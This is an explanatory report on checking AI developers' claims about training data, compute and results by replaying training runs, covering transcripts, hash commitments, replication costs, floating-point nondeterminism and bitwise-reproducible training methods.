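# Repeating AI training runs to check claims about their data and results: the cost of exact replication and the cheaper alternatives

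## What does a trainer claim about a run, and how could repeating it check the claim?

The developer of an AI model usually publishes some account of which data it used, how much computation the training took, and how well the model scores on standard tests. Outsiders mostly take such accounts on trust. One way to check them is to train the model again on the same data, by the same method, and see whether the same model comes out.

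Here, the trainer is the party that trained the model and makes claims about the run, and the auditor is the party that checks those claims. Much of the literature calls them the prover and the verifier. In a full replication, the auditor repeats every step of the run from its starting weights. This is the most direct check, but it takes about as much computation as the original run, and on ordinary hardware the second run ends with slightly different numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that need less computation but provide most of the same assurance.

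### A training run, step by step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model, for example, takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training is the search for weights that make these probabilities accurate.

The core of the procedure fits on one line, as Jia, Yaghini and colleagues show in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer draws the starting weights, W₀, at random. It then takes a batch, a small group of examples from the training data, runs the model on it and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions fell from the right answers. Calculus supplies the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. The trainer moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

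Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the average loss over the batch, ∇L is its gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the update. One such update is a training step, and the weights after the last step are the finished model. Most trainers use a more elaborate rule. The popular optimizer Adam, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses both to compute each update. These averages are the optimizer's state, and resuming a run in the middle requires them along with the weights.

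The current weights, the optimizer's state, the next batch and the settings determine the next weights, apart from numerical noise. An auditor who has them can therefore repeat part of a run without starting from the beginning.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents a run that trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about 28 days. The run had 80,957 steps, and in its main phase each step used 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. Engineering problems broke the run into seven stretches, each of which restarted from an earlier saved state, and the software skipped ten updates under a rule against sudden jumps in the gradient. The training record should include these restarts and skipped updates, because an auditor who applied those ten updates would arrive at different weights.

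A training run uses randomness to set the starting weights and to order the data. The randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is the same every time that seed is used. Donaghy and colleagues used one seed, 42, for the whole run. Together with the dataset, the seed determines which source (web pages, code, mathematics) supplies the next document and the order of documents within each source. Anyone with both can therefore work out exactly what any batch contained.

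The trainer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and, where needed, the optimizer's state. Trainers do this anyway, so that they don't lose the run if hardware fails. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints; in OPEN-1B it is 100 steps long. Checkpoints make replay possible, in which the auditor loads a checkpoint, repeats selected steps or segments, and compares the results with the trainer's records.

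To repeat a run, the auditor needs a good record of it from the trainer. This record, called the training transcript, contains the data in order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) represents it as T = {D, M, W}, where D is the ordered data, W is the series of checkpoints, and M is everything else the auditor needs to reproduce the process. M can be a long list. For example, the inventory in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) includes the exact version of the training scripts, the software libraries, the type of chip and the version of its driver.

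### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A trainer could tidy up a transcript after the fact, and the standard protection against this comes from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one letter gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A trainer can therefore publish the hash of its dataset on the day training begins and keep the dataset itself secret. This is a commitment: it fixes the data in advance without revealing them. When the auditor later receives the file, it computes the hash and compares. (If outsiders might guess the contents, the trainer adds some random characters before hashing, so that they cannot test their guesses.)

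A Merkle tree extends the idea to collections. Suppose a dataset has four documents, A, B, C and D. The trainer hashes each one, then hashes the first two hashes together to get h(AB) and the other two to get h(CD). It then hashes h(AB) and h(CD) together to get the root, and publishes only the root. To show that C belongs to the dataset, the trainer gives the auditor C, the hash of D, and h(AB). The auditor hashes C, hashes the result together with the hash of D to get h(CD), hashes h(AB) and h(CD) together, and checks that the result matches the published root, all without seeing A, B or D. For a million documents, the same check takes about twenty hashes.

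Jia and colleagues require the trainer to record a hash of every batch, because a dishonest trainer might otherwise publish made-up checkpoints first and construct data to fit them later. The hashes commit the trainer to a record, but that record can still be false. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), an intact chain of hashes and an exact replay of the log establish that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

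### Four kinds of claim

Trainers make four kinds of claims about their runs: that they used certain data, that they did not use certain data, that they used a certain amount of computation, and that they obtained a certain result. Even if an auditor repeats a run from the declared starting weights, with the declared data and code, and gets exactly the weights the trainer published, how much this proves depends on the claim.

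Repeating a run is a good way to check a claim that it used certain data. If the repeat matches, the declared data does produce the published weights, and finding different data that produces the same weights would probably be very hard. The auditor also has to check the starting weights, because a trainer could declare the finished weights to be the random starting weights and say that no training took place, as Shavit notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Jia and colleagues consider a thief who trains a stolen model for a few more steps and claims that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. They propose testing statistically whether the starting weights look like draws from the stated distribution or, if the run builds on an earlier model, requiring a separate proof for that model.

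Even a perfect match doesn't show where the file's contents came from. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) state in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on a Swiss family of language models, that they trained only on openly available data, respected website owners' opt-outs retroactively and excluded restrictively licensed material. An auditor who repeated their run could confirm that the released files produce the released weights, but would have to compare the files with licences and opt-out notices to confirm the claims about the data.

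Claims that certain data were not used are harder to check. If the declared data account for every step from a random start, and the replay matches exactly, the trainer cannot have used undeclared data (data left out of the transcript). An auditor who replays only some segments could miss undeclared data in the others, and one who accepts small differences as numerical noise may miss a small addition. Choi and colleagues concede that their method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). Even an exact match cannot rule out that a forbidden book entered the declared dataset as a paraphrase, or through the output of another model trained on it.

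A contractor may overstate how much computation it used in order to collect its fee, and a developer may understate it to stay below a legal threshold. Repeating a run from its transcript lets a verifier count the steps and the arithmetic in each, and so check the figure for that run. It doesn't reveal other runs. Shavit points out that a company could not prove it had trained no other models in secret by publishing transcripts of its large runs. A trainer might also split one long run into several short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended, and report them separately. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known generator. The final run's transcript omits failed attempts and preliminary experiments, which can account for a large part of the total computation.

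Anyone who has a model's weights can often check a reported result by running the test again, without retraining. Donaghy and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and got exactly the published score of 26.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. Repeating the training can also show that the declared recipe produces a model with that score, which the inventor of a new training method has to demonstrate. It does not show that the score is a good measure of ability, since the test questions may have been in the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reported this overlap. A confirmed result also does not show that customers are getting the model that was tested. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*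 (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) describes a separate check for this, in which the company that hosts the model compares a hash of the deployed weights with a hash of the audited ones.

### Who wants the check, and where the idea came from

A customer who pays a contractor to train a model supplies the data and wants to know whether the contractor did the work. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme in which the customer publishes the initial model, the dataset and the procedure. The contractor trains the model and commits to its checkpoints, then a committee repeats randomly selected intervals of the training. The contractor gets paid only if every repeated interval passes. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies sealed records and selective replay to outsourced fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model.

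A conference reviewer wants to know whether a new method beats the old one for the reason its inventors give or because of some advantage they did not mention. Reviewers can rarely find out by retraining. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites 60,000 submissions in one year to a single machine-learning conference, ICLR. It proposes that trainers produce evidence that lets others check whether a given sample was used in the run.

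Copyright holders mostly care about the negative claim, but they struggle to test it because they seldom see a transcript. Chan and colleagues imagined strengthening their position through a public trust that would license web data to developers and then check that each developer had used only the trust's data.

In Shavit's proposal, regulators and treaty partners would audit training runs. A government might want to know whether a company had trained a model on code for cyberattacks or used more computation than agreed, and two governments might want to check each other for the same things. Shavit's precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states use uranium centrifuges for energy, not weapons.

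Jia and colleagues introduced proof of learning in 2021, a scheme that uses checkpoints and replay to show that the trainer did the work of training a model. They intended it for disputes over who owns a model and for training that a model's owner outsources to untrusted machines, and they assumed that a dishonest trainer would want to use less computation than honest training takes. Shavit's 2023 paper dropped that assumption, since a state that wants to hide a forbidden run may be willing to use twice the computation. In his design, AI chips record hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, inspectors collect the hashes from a sample of chips, and the trainer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one. He ruled out rerunning everything because of the cost and the numerical noise, because trainers would not want to reveal their data and weights, and because a clever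 trainer might prepare a second, false transcript that ends in the same weights. Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took up the narrower problem of convincing an auditor which data produced a given set of weights, and called a protocol that does this a proof of training data.

### What developers disclose

Nobody can repeat a run without the transcript, so who can try depends on what the developer releases. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish three existing levels of release and add a fourth.

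| Level | What the developer releases | What an outsider can attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access to the model through an app or a programming interface | Put questions to the model and score the answers |
| Open-weight | The final weights as well | Run any test on the weights; no repetition, because the data are missing |
| Fully open | Data, code and recipe as well, often with intermediate checkpoints | Repeat the run and obtain a similar model |
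| Fully auditable | Also a hash for every step, and software that gives the same bits on different hardware | Repeat any single step and demand an exact match |

GPT, Claude and Gemini are closed. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek are open-weight, and OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia are fully open. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another fully open release, which includes checkpoints from every major stage of training.

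A model's level also depends on the models it was built from. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) denies the label "fully open" to DR Tulu, a research assistant whose own training pipeline is public, because DR Tulu starts from an open-weight model whose original data are not fully available. An auditor could repeat DR Tulu's own training but would learn nothing about how the starting model was trained. Apertus 1.5 also starts from earlier weights, those of Apertus 1.0, but that earlier run has a public record too, covering 15 trillion tokens, so an auditor with enough computers could in principle repeat the training from its random initial weights.

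Fully open models are a minority, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they still trail open-weight models in ability, though the gap is sometimes small. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a fully open model with 32 billion weights comes within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code. Large companies' average score in the index by Wan and colleagues fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data and training computation were among the topics on which they disclosed least. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, although all three release their models' weights. For most widely used models, therefore, only an auditor who can compel disclosure by contract, law or treaty could obtain a transcript to repeat.

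## What does it cost to repeat a whole training run?

An auditor who has a full transcript still has to pay for the computation. The cost depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations the original run took, because a full replication repeats them all.

### Counting the operations

Each token that passes through a language model in training costs about six operations per weight. On the way forward, the model multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. On the way back, it needs a multiplication and an addition to work out the gradient for that weight, and another of each to pass the error signal to the layer before. This gives the usual rule:

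operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The rule leaves out smaller items, such as the comparisons between tokens in the model's attention layers. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, the rule counts only the weights that the token uses. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them per token, so each token takes less than a tenth of the computation it would take in a model that uses 405 billion.

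Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good example because Meta published so much about it. It has 405 billion weights, uses all of them for every token, and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40 percent utilization, meaning 40 percent of that maximum, the cluster performs about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would take about 68 days to finish the run.

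To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu, who write for the research group Epoch AI, assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 40 percent utilization, training Llama 3.1 405B takes 26.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $40 million to $80 million. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites somewhat higher published estimates of $60 million to $120 million. At the same utilization, that range corresponds to a price of about $2.25 to $4.50 per chip-hour.

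The same calculation for runs of other sizes gives:

| Run | Operations | H100 chip-hours at 40% utilization | Rental at $1.50–$3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 2,700 | $4,000–$8,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 26.7 million | $40–80 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 70 million | $105–210 million |
| A run of 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁷ | 700 million | $1.1–2.1 billion |

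The estimated cost depends heavily on the utilization figure. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and much less for reinforcement learning, where the model spends most of its time generating text. OPEN-1B's training ran on 48 chips for about 28 days, or some 32,000 chip-hours, twelve times the figure in the table. Its software gives the same bits on different hardware but runs more slowly as a result, and an auditor who wants an exact match has to use that same software. Even so, repeating the run would cost less than $100,000, which a university could afford.

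### Frontier runs in 2026

Most developers no longer publish how many operations they used to train their best models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relayed the company's clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

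Repeating a typical Claude training run would probably cost less than about $200 million, and perhaps far less. Anthropic could easily afford this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the whole year, according to Epoch AI. These budgets also pay for research and for answering customers' questions.

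Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a 2025 estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips and would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. An auditor would need a cluster of the kind that only the largest companies own to repeat such a run.

### What a repetition saves and what it adds

The auditor pays only for the run that produced the model, which is a small part of what the model cost to develop. Before that run, a company tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. They estimate 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market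 filings in early 2026 disclosed their research compute.

These shares have wide error bars, and they measure spending, not the number of operations. Chips probably sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of the operations is probably higher than its share of the spending. But the auditor also avoids most of the researchers' salaries and the cost of collecting and cleaning the data, which Denain and Wu's totals leave out. The auditor can also skip some of the work in the final run. For example, each time OPEN-1B's training restarted from a saved state, the steps after that state were lost and had no effect on the finished weights.

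The auditor also needs hardware similar enough to the trainer's for the results to be comparable. Such hardware gets harder to find over time. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it. An auditor who wants to repeat a 2024 run in 2029 may have to look for old chips.

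Storage is a smaller problem. One copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights, at two bytes each, takes 810 gigabytes. A full checkpoint stores a more precise copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages, all at four bytes per number, and takes about 4.9 terabytes. A hundred such checkpoints fill about 490 terabytes, which is a lot for an auditor's office but little for a data centre with 16,384 chips.

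The auditor also needs people who can get someone else's training code running on a large cluster. AI agents can do some of this work, but not reliably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involve launching one. Repeating a run involves a lot of launching, and the auditor has to do it on a cluster the code wasn't written for.

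Secrecy adds to the cost. The trainer will not want its weights and data on the auditor's machines, and the auditor has no reason to trust the trainer's. Shavit therefore proposes a neutral cluster that both sides trust, cut off from outside networks. He intends it for small amounts of computation, and expects that even then it may be hard to keep such clusters compatible with the trainers' own. A full replication of Llama 3.1 405B in 68 days would need a neutral cluster as large as Meta's.

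### Repeating segments in parallel

The auditor can repeat the segments between checkpoints in parallel, because the transcript contains the checkpoints. One machine can train from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 1 while another trains from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2. The trainer has to work through the run in order, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. If the starting weights are legitimate and every segment ends exactly where the next one begins, the segments together make up a complete repetition of the run.

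Repeating segments of a training run in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the computation. If Llama 3.1 405B's run had 100 equal segments, an auditor with 100 clusters, each as large as the original, could repeat all of them in about 16 hours instead of 68 days. That would take 1.6 million H100s, or about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity as Epoch AI counted it in January 2026. It would still use 26.7 million chip-hours, plus a little for loading the checkpoints.

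For small models, an auditor can easily save time by repeating segments of the run in parallel. OPEN-1B's checkpoints are 100 steps apart, which divides the run into about 810 segments of roughly 50 minutes each. With 39,000 chips, an auditor could repeat all four weeks of training in an hour. With fewer chips, the repeat would take longer but use the same total chip time.

Working by segments also limits the small differences that build up over a long run when the auditor's hardware does not give exactly the same bits as the trainer's. The auditor starts each segment from the trainer's own checkpoint, which resets the difference to zero. However, the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept at the end of each segment, and a dishonest trainer can try to hide manipulation within that tolerance.

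### Why better algorithms do not make it cheaper

Better training algorithms lower the cost of training an equally good model, but not of exactly repeating an old run, which has to use the original algorithm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models across years, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Kaplan credits the same kind of progress for Anthropic's modest training runs. If the sixfold rate held for two years after Llama 3.1 405B, a developer could train an equally good model with a thirty-sixth of the operations, for about $1 million to $2 million.

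But this would be a different model. It might have fewer weights, cleaner data or a better optimizer, and any of these would change the resulting weights. An auditor checking whether Meta's declared data and method produced its published weights has to use the same data and method, even if they look wasteful two years later. The repetition still takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so its price falls only if each operation gets cheaper, through better chips, lower rental prices or software that keeps the chips busier without changing the arithmetic. A new chip that saves money by computing with fewer digits would not help, because it would change the results.

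The cheap approach can support the weaker claim that openly described methods can produce a model this good, but it cannot show what the trainer did.

### If an authority repeated every run

Shavit, and later Choi and colleagues, reject full replication as a routine tool of government because of its cost. A government that repeated every training run would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers together spend on training, doubling the world's training compute.

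The argument is sound if "everything" includes experiments, but few rules would require repeating those. If the authority repeated only the final runs of released models, the bill would still be large, but Denain and Wu's figures suggest it would be about a tenth to a quarter of what developers spend on research compute, rather than as much again.

But a trainer could then claim that a forbidden run was an experiment. Shavit's scheme guards against this by requiring a transcript for every run that an inspected chip took part in, however small, because an inspector cannot tell the size of a run from the fragment of weights found on one chip. An authority could collect all the transcripts and repeat only the large runs, but it would need another way to check that the small ones were really small.

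Repeating only the runs above a legal threshold would limit their number but might not reduce the cost by much. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. If each used only the threshold amount, repeating all of them would cost roughly $1 billion to $6 billion at the rental prices above. Many will use more, and a single run of 10²⁷ operations costs as much to repeat as a hundred at the threshold. The few largest runs, which a regulator would most want to check, would therefore account for most of the cost.

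If the authority instead repeated ten runs a year, each of 10²⁶ operations, it would need about 80,000 H100s working all year, about half a percent of the world total in January 2026, and would pay $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. A large government could afford that. The chips exist as well, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Total cost therefore does not rule out occasional full replication.

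Replaying only a random sample of runs may not deter cheating. If the authority picks ten runs at random from a hundred, a trainer with one false transcript has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a check. A severe penalty might still deter a company, but probably not a state that sees the forbidden model as vital to its security. For the same money, the authority could replay a tenth of every run, so that no trainer could count on avoiding a check altogether.

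Making the trainer pay for replication shifts the cost but doesn't reduce it. A company whose final runs take 10 percent of its research compute would spend 10 percent more on research compute, while one with MiniMax's share would spend 23 percent more. Shavit thinks that trainers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent, and he notes that in arms control very strict verification may make states less likely to comply. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also say that only single-digit percentages make economic sense at the frontier. Full replication adds 100 percent to the cost of the run itself, while the checks that Choi and colleagues propose instead add as little as 1.3 percent.

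## Why does the same recipe give different weights, and can that be prevented?

An auditor who loads a trainer's checkpoint and repeats a segment of training with the same data and code will usually get slightly different weights. This happens because chips round almost every number they compute, and two chips often round at different points in the calculation, even though each training step has only one mathematically correct answer.

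### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating point, which works like scientific notation. Some bits hold the digits of the number and others hold the power of two that multiplies them. The 16-bit format FP16 has one bit for the sign, five for the power and ten for the digits. Its largest number is 65,504 and its next largest is 65,472, so a chip has to round any result between them.

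Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a simple example of the consequences. Take the FP16 numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1, and add them in two ways:

(65,504 + −65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 + −65,504 = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. FP16 cannot represent that number, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost. Both chips are working correctly, but floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, can give different results depending on the order in which the numbers are added.

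The effect is usually much smaller than this and shows up only in the last digits. Using more digits makes it smaller still but doesn't remove it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) added 10.02, 13.1628 (shortened here) and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding them in two different orders gave different sums, which still differed after rounding to 16 bits.

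### Where two runs come apart

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, consists of long sums of products. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines the parts. Different GPU models vary in the number and size of their computing units, so their software splits the sums differently. Even on a single GPU, the order of addition can change from run to run if the threads add their parts as soon as they finish, because some wait longer for data from memory.

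GPU models also differ in the circuits that do the arithmetic. In tests by Badash and colleagues, Nvidia's Tensor Cores, which specialize in matrix multiplication, handled sixteen products at a time. In the A100's generation, the circuit adds the first eight products to the running total and then adds the other eight. In the H100's generation, it adds all sixteen at once and keeps 25 binary digits during the addition instead of 24. When the researchers multiplied two short lists of numbers whose exact product is 0.002, an A100 returned 0.0020, while an L40S, another Nvidia GPU, returned 0.

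A second source of divergence is an instruction called fused multiply-add. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. If the chip rounds the product before subtracting, it gets 1.51 − 1.51 = 0. With the fused instruction, it rounds only at the end and gets 0.0029. The compiler, which translates the training code into machine instructions, uses the fused version in different places for different chips.

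Chips also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero. In 32-bit floating point, numbers smaller than about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, called subnormal numbers, have fewer digits of precision and are slow to compute with. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default.

Random numbers cause larger differences. A seed fixes a sequence only for a particular generator, and each chip maker supplies its own generator. Srivastava and colleagues found that even Nvidia's GPUs could produce different numbers from the same seed. The training library PyTorch produced identical lists of random numbers on all of them up to a length of 40,960. At 40,961 an older GPU's list differed from the others, and at 69,633 the RTX 2080 Ti's did too, because PyTorch splits longer lists across parallel threads. Many training runs need such lists for dropout, which switches off random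 parts of the network at each step. The researchers avoided the problem by generating long lists in pieces of at most 40,960 numbers.

The number of chips can change the data in each batch. Ordinary data loaders give each chip its own queue of examples and often its own random number generator, so a run on 64 chips may group examples into different batches than a run on 48. The two runs then compute different gradients even with exact arithmetic.

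Finally, each chip in a cluster computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and the chips then add these gradients together. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, sets the order of addition according to the number of chips and the connections between them. Donaghy and colleagues compared one such sum with the same sum on a single device and found a relative difference of about 10⁻¹¹, which is tiny but enough to change the hash. Averaging the gradients afterwards can also change the last digit, because a CPU divides while an Nvidia GPU multiplies by the reciprocal, and the two results can differ unless the divisor is a power of two.

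### How small differences grow

An error in one training step carries over into all later ones. Let δᵢ be the difference between the weights of two runs after step i. For the simple training rule with learning rate η, and while the difference is small,

δᵢ ≈ δᵢ₋₁ − ηH · δᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the new rounding difference from step i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. A step pulls the two runs together in directions where the loss curves gently upwards, as in a valley, and pushes them apart in directions where it curves downwards, as at the top of a ridge. If a difference grew by 0.1 percent per step, it would be about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. Real growth rates vary by direction and over the course of the run.

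Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. When they repeated the training on other types of GPU in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the distance between the weights of the original and repeated runs kept increasing. The finished models can have similar accuracy and still give different answers to individual questions.

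The noise is still small compared with other variation in training. Across ten pairs of models, changing the GPU moved the weights by a distance of 1.1 on average, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133. A user would have little reason to prefer one GPU's model over the other's, but an auditor who compares hashes will find a mismatch if even one bit differs.

### Determinism on one type of chip

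Determinism means the same computation gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. Bitwise reproducibility is stricter and requires the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Most training libraries have a deterministic mode, but it doesn't provide bitwise reproducibility. With this mode on and the seed and software version fixed, Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but different results when they switched to another type.

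Determinism also helps the trainer. Whenever OPEN-1B's training restarted, the engineers compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes to check that the restart had worked.

On one type of chip, determinism can add fairly little overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent when training Llama 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on eight H100s. They fixed the algorithm for each matrix multiplication, used a deterministic version of the attention code, and chose a communication method that always adds numbers in the same order. Most of the overhead came from the backward pass through the attention layers. They expect newer attention software to reduce it.

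This figure does not cover the largest runs. In the Llama 7B test, each chip stored only part of the weights but carried out whole matrix multiplications on its own part of the batch. Very large models often also need tensor parallelism, which splits a single multiplication among several chips, which then add up their partial results in every layer. The communication method from the Llama test isn't deterministic for such sums above 128 megabytes, and the settings that force a fixed order reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software for this case.

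The auditor also needs the same type of chip as the trainer. Three research groups have each tried a different way to remove that requirement.

### Sharing the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues' method relies on hardware noise starting in the last digits. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result to 32 bits. The auditor does the same on a different GPU. Rounding removes the digits in which the two results differ, so the rounded numbers usually match.

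Occasionally, however, the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001. The trainer rounds down to 2 and the auditor rounds up to 3. A single mismatch is enough to make the two runs diverge. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor uses the log to correct its 3 to a 2.

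Copying the trainer's rounding direction every time would sometimes cause errors. Suppose the trainer computes 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor computes 1.9999. The auditor should round up to 2, but would get 1 by rounding down as the trainer did. The trainer therefore records "up" or "down" only when its result differs from the rounded number by more than a set threshold, and otherwise records "ignore". The threshold depends on the operation, because convolutions contain long sums and so differ more between GPUs than normalization layers do.

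The researchers tested this on Nvidia's A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. They trained ResNet-50 for 100 passes over the 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and fine-tuned GPT-2 for one pass over 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. Every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights when they used the log, but rounding without it did not.

The log is large because the trainer cannot tell in advance which roundings the auditor will need to correct. Each step of the ResNet-50 run involved about 456 million roundings, of which the auditor had to correct only about 25. Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte (3⁵ = 243, which is less than 256). After further compression, the log still took 96 megabytes per step. At that rate, the whole run of about 78,000 steps would need about 7.5 terabytes, compared with 92 megabytes for the model's weights.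 The GPT-2 log took about 20 megabytes per step.

In these tests, rounding to 27 bits instead of 32 removed the need for corrections and did not change the models' accuracy. But the coarser rounding slowed training, and a mismatch could still occur in a longer run. In the main tests, rounding and logging made each step take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Higher precision also slows training, and the slowdown would be large for a trainer that now computes in 16 bits, because AI chips do 16-bit arithmetic much faster than 32-bit. The method has not yet been adapted to training on many chips at once.

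A dishonest trainer could try to exploit the log. If the auditor's result lies close to a rounding boundary in n places, the trainer can pick the model it prefers from 2ⁿ slightly different ones. Srivastava and colleagues think this would hardly ever be enough to plant a particular backdoor, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave the question open. Their argument holds only if the auditor rejects a logged rounding direction wherever its own result is far from a boundary.

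### Simulating the trainer's chip

*Hawkeye* leaves the trainer's computation unchanged and makes the auditor's computer imitate the trainer's GPU. Nvidia doesn't publish exactly how its Tensor Cores add and round, so Badash and colleagues worked it out from experiments.

For example, they measured how many digits the circuit keeps by making it add 1, −1 and a tiny number, 2⁻ᶜ. The correct answer is 2⁻ᶜ, but if the circuit drops digits that small when it lines up the three numbers, the answer is 0. They increased c until the answer became 0. To find the order of addition, they filled some of the sixteen positions with huge numbers that cancel and put small numbers in the others. If the small numbers still counted in the total, the circuit must have added the huge numbers to each other first. Other tests showed that the circuit cuts off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

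The researchers used these results to write a program that does the same arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Its output matched the GPUs' bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The tests covered three generations of Nvidia GPUs and three number formats. The program also exactly reproduced products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

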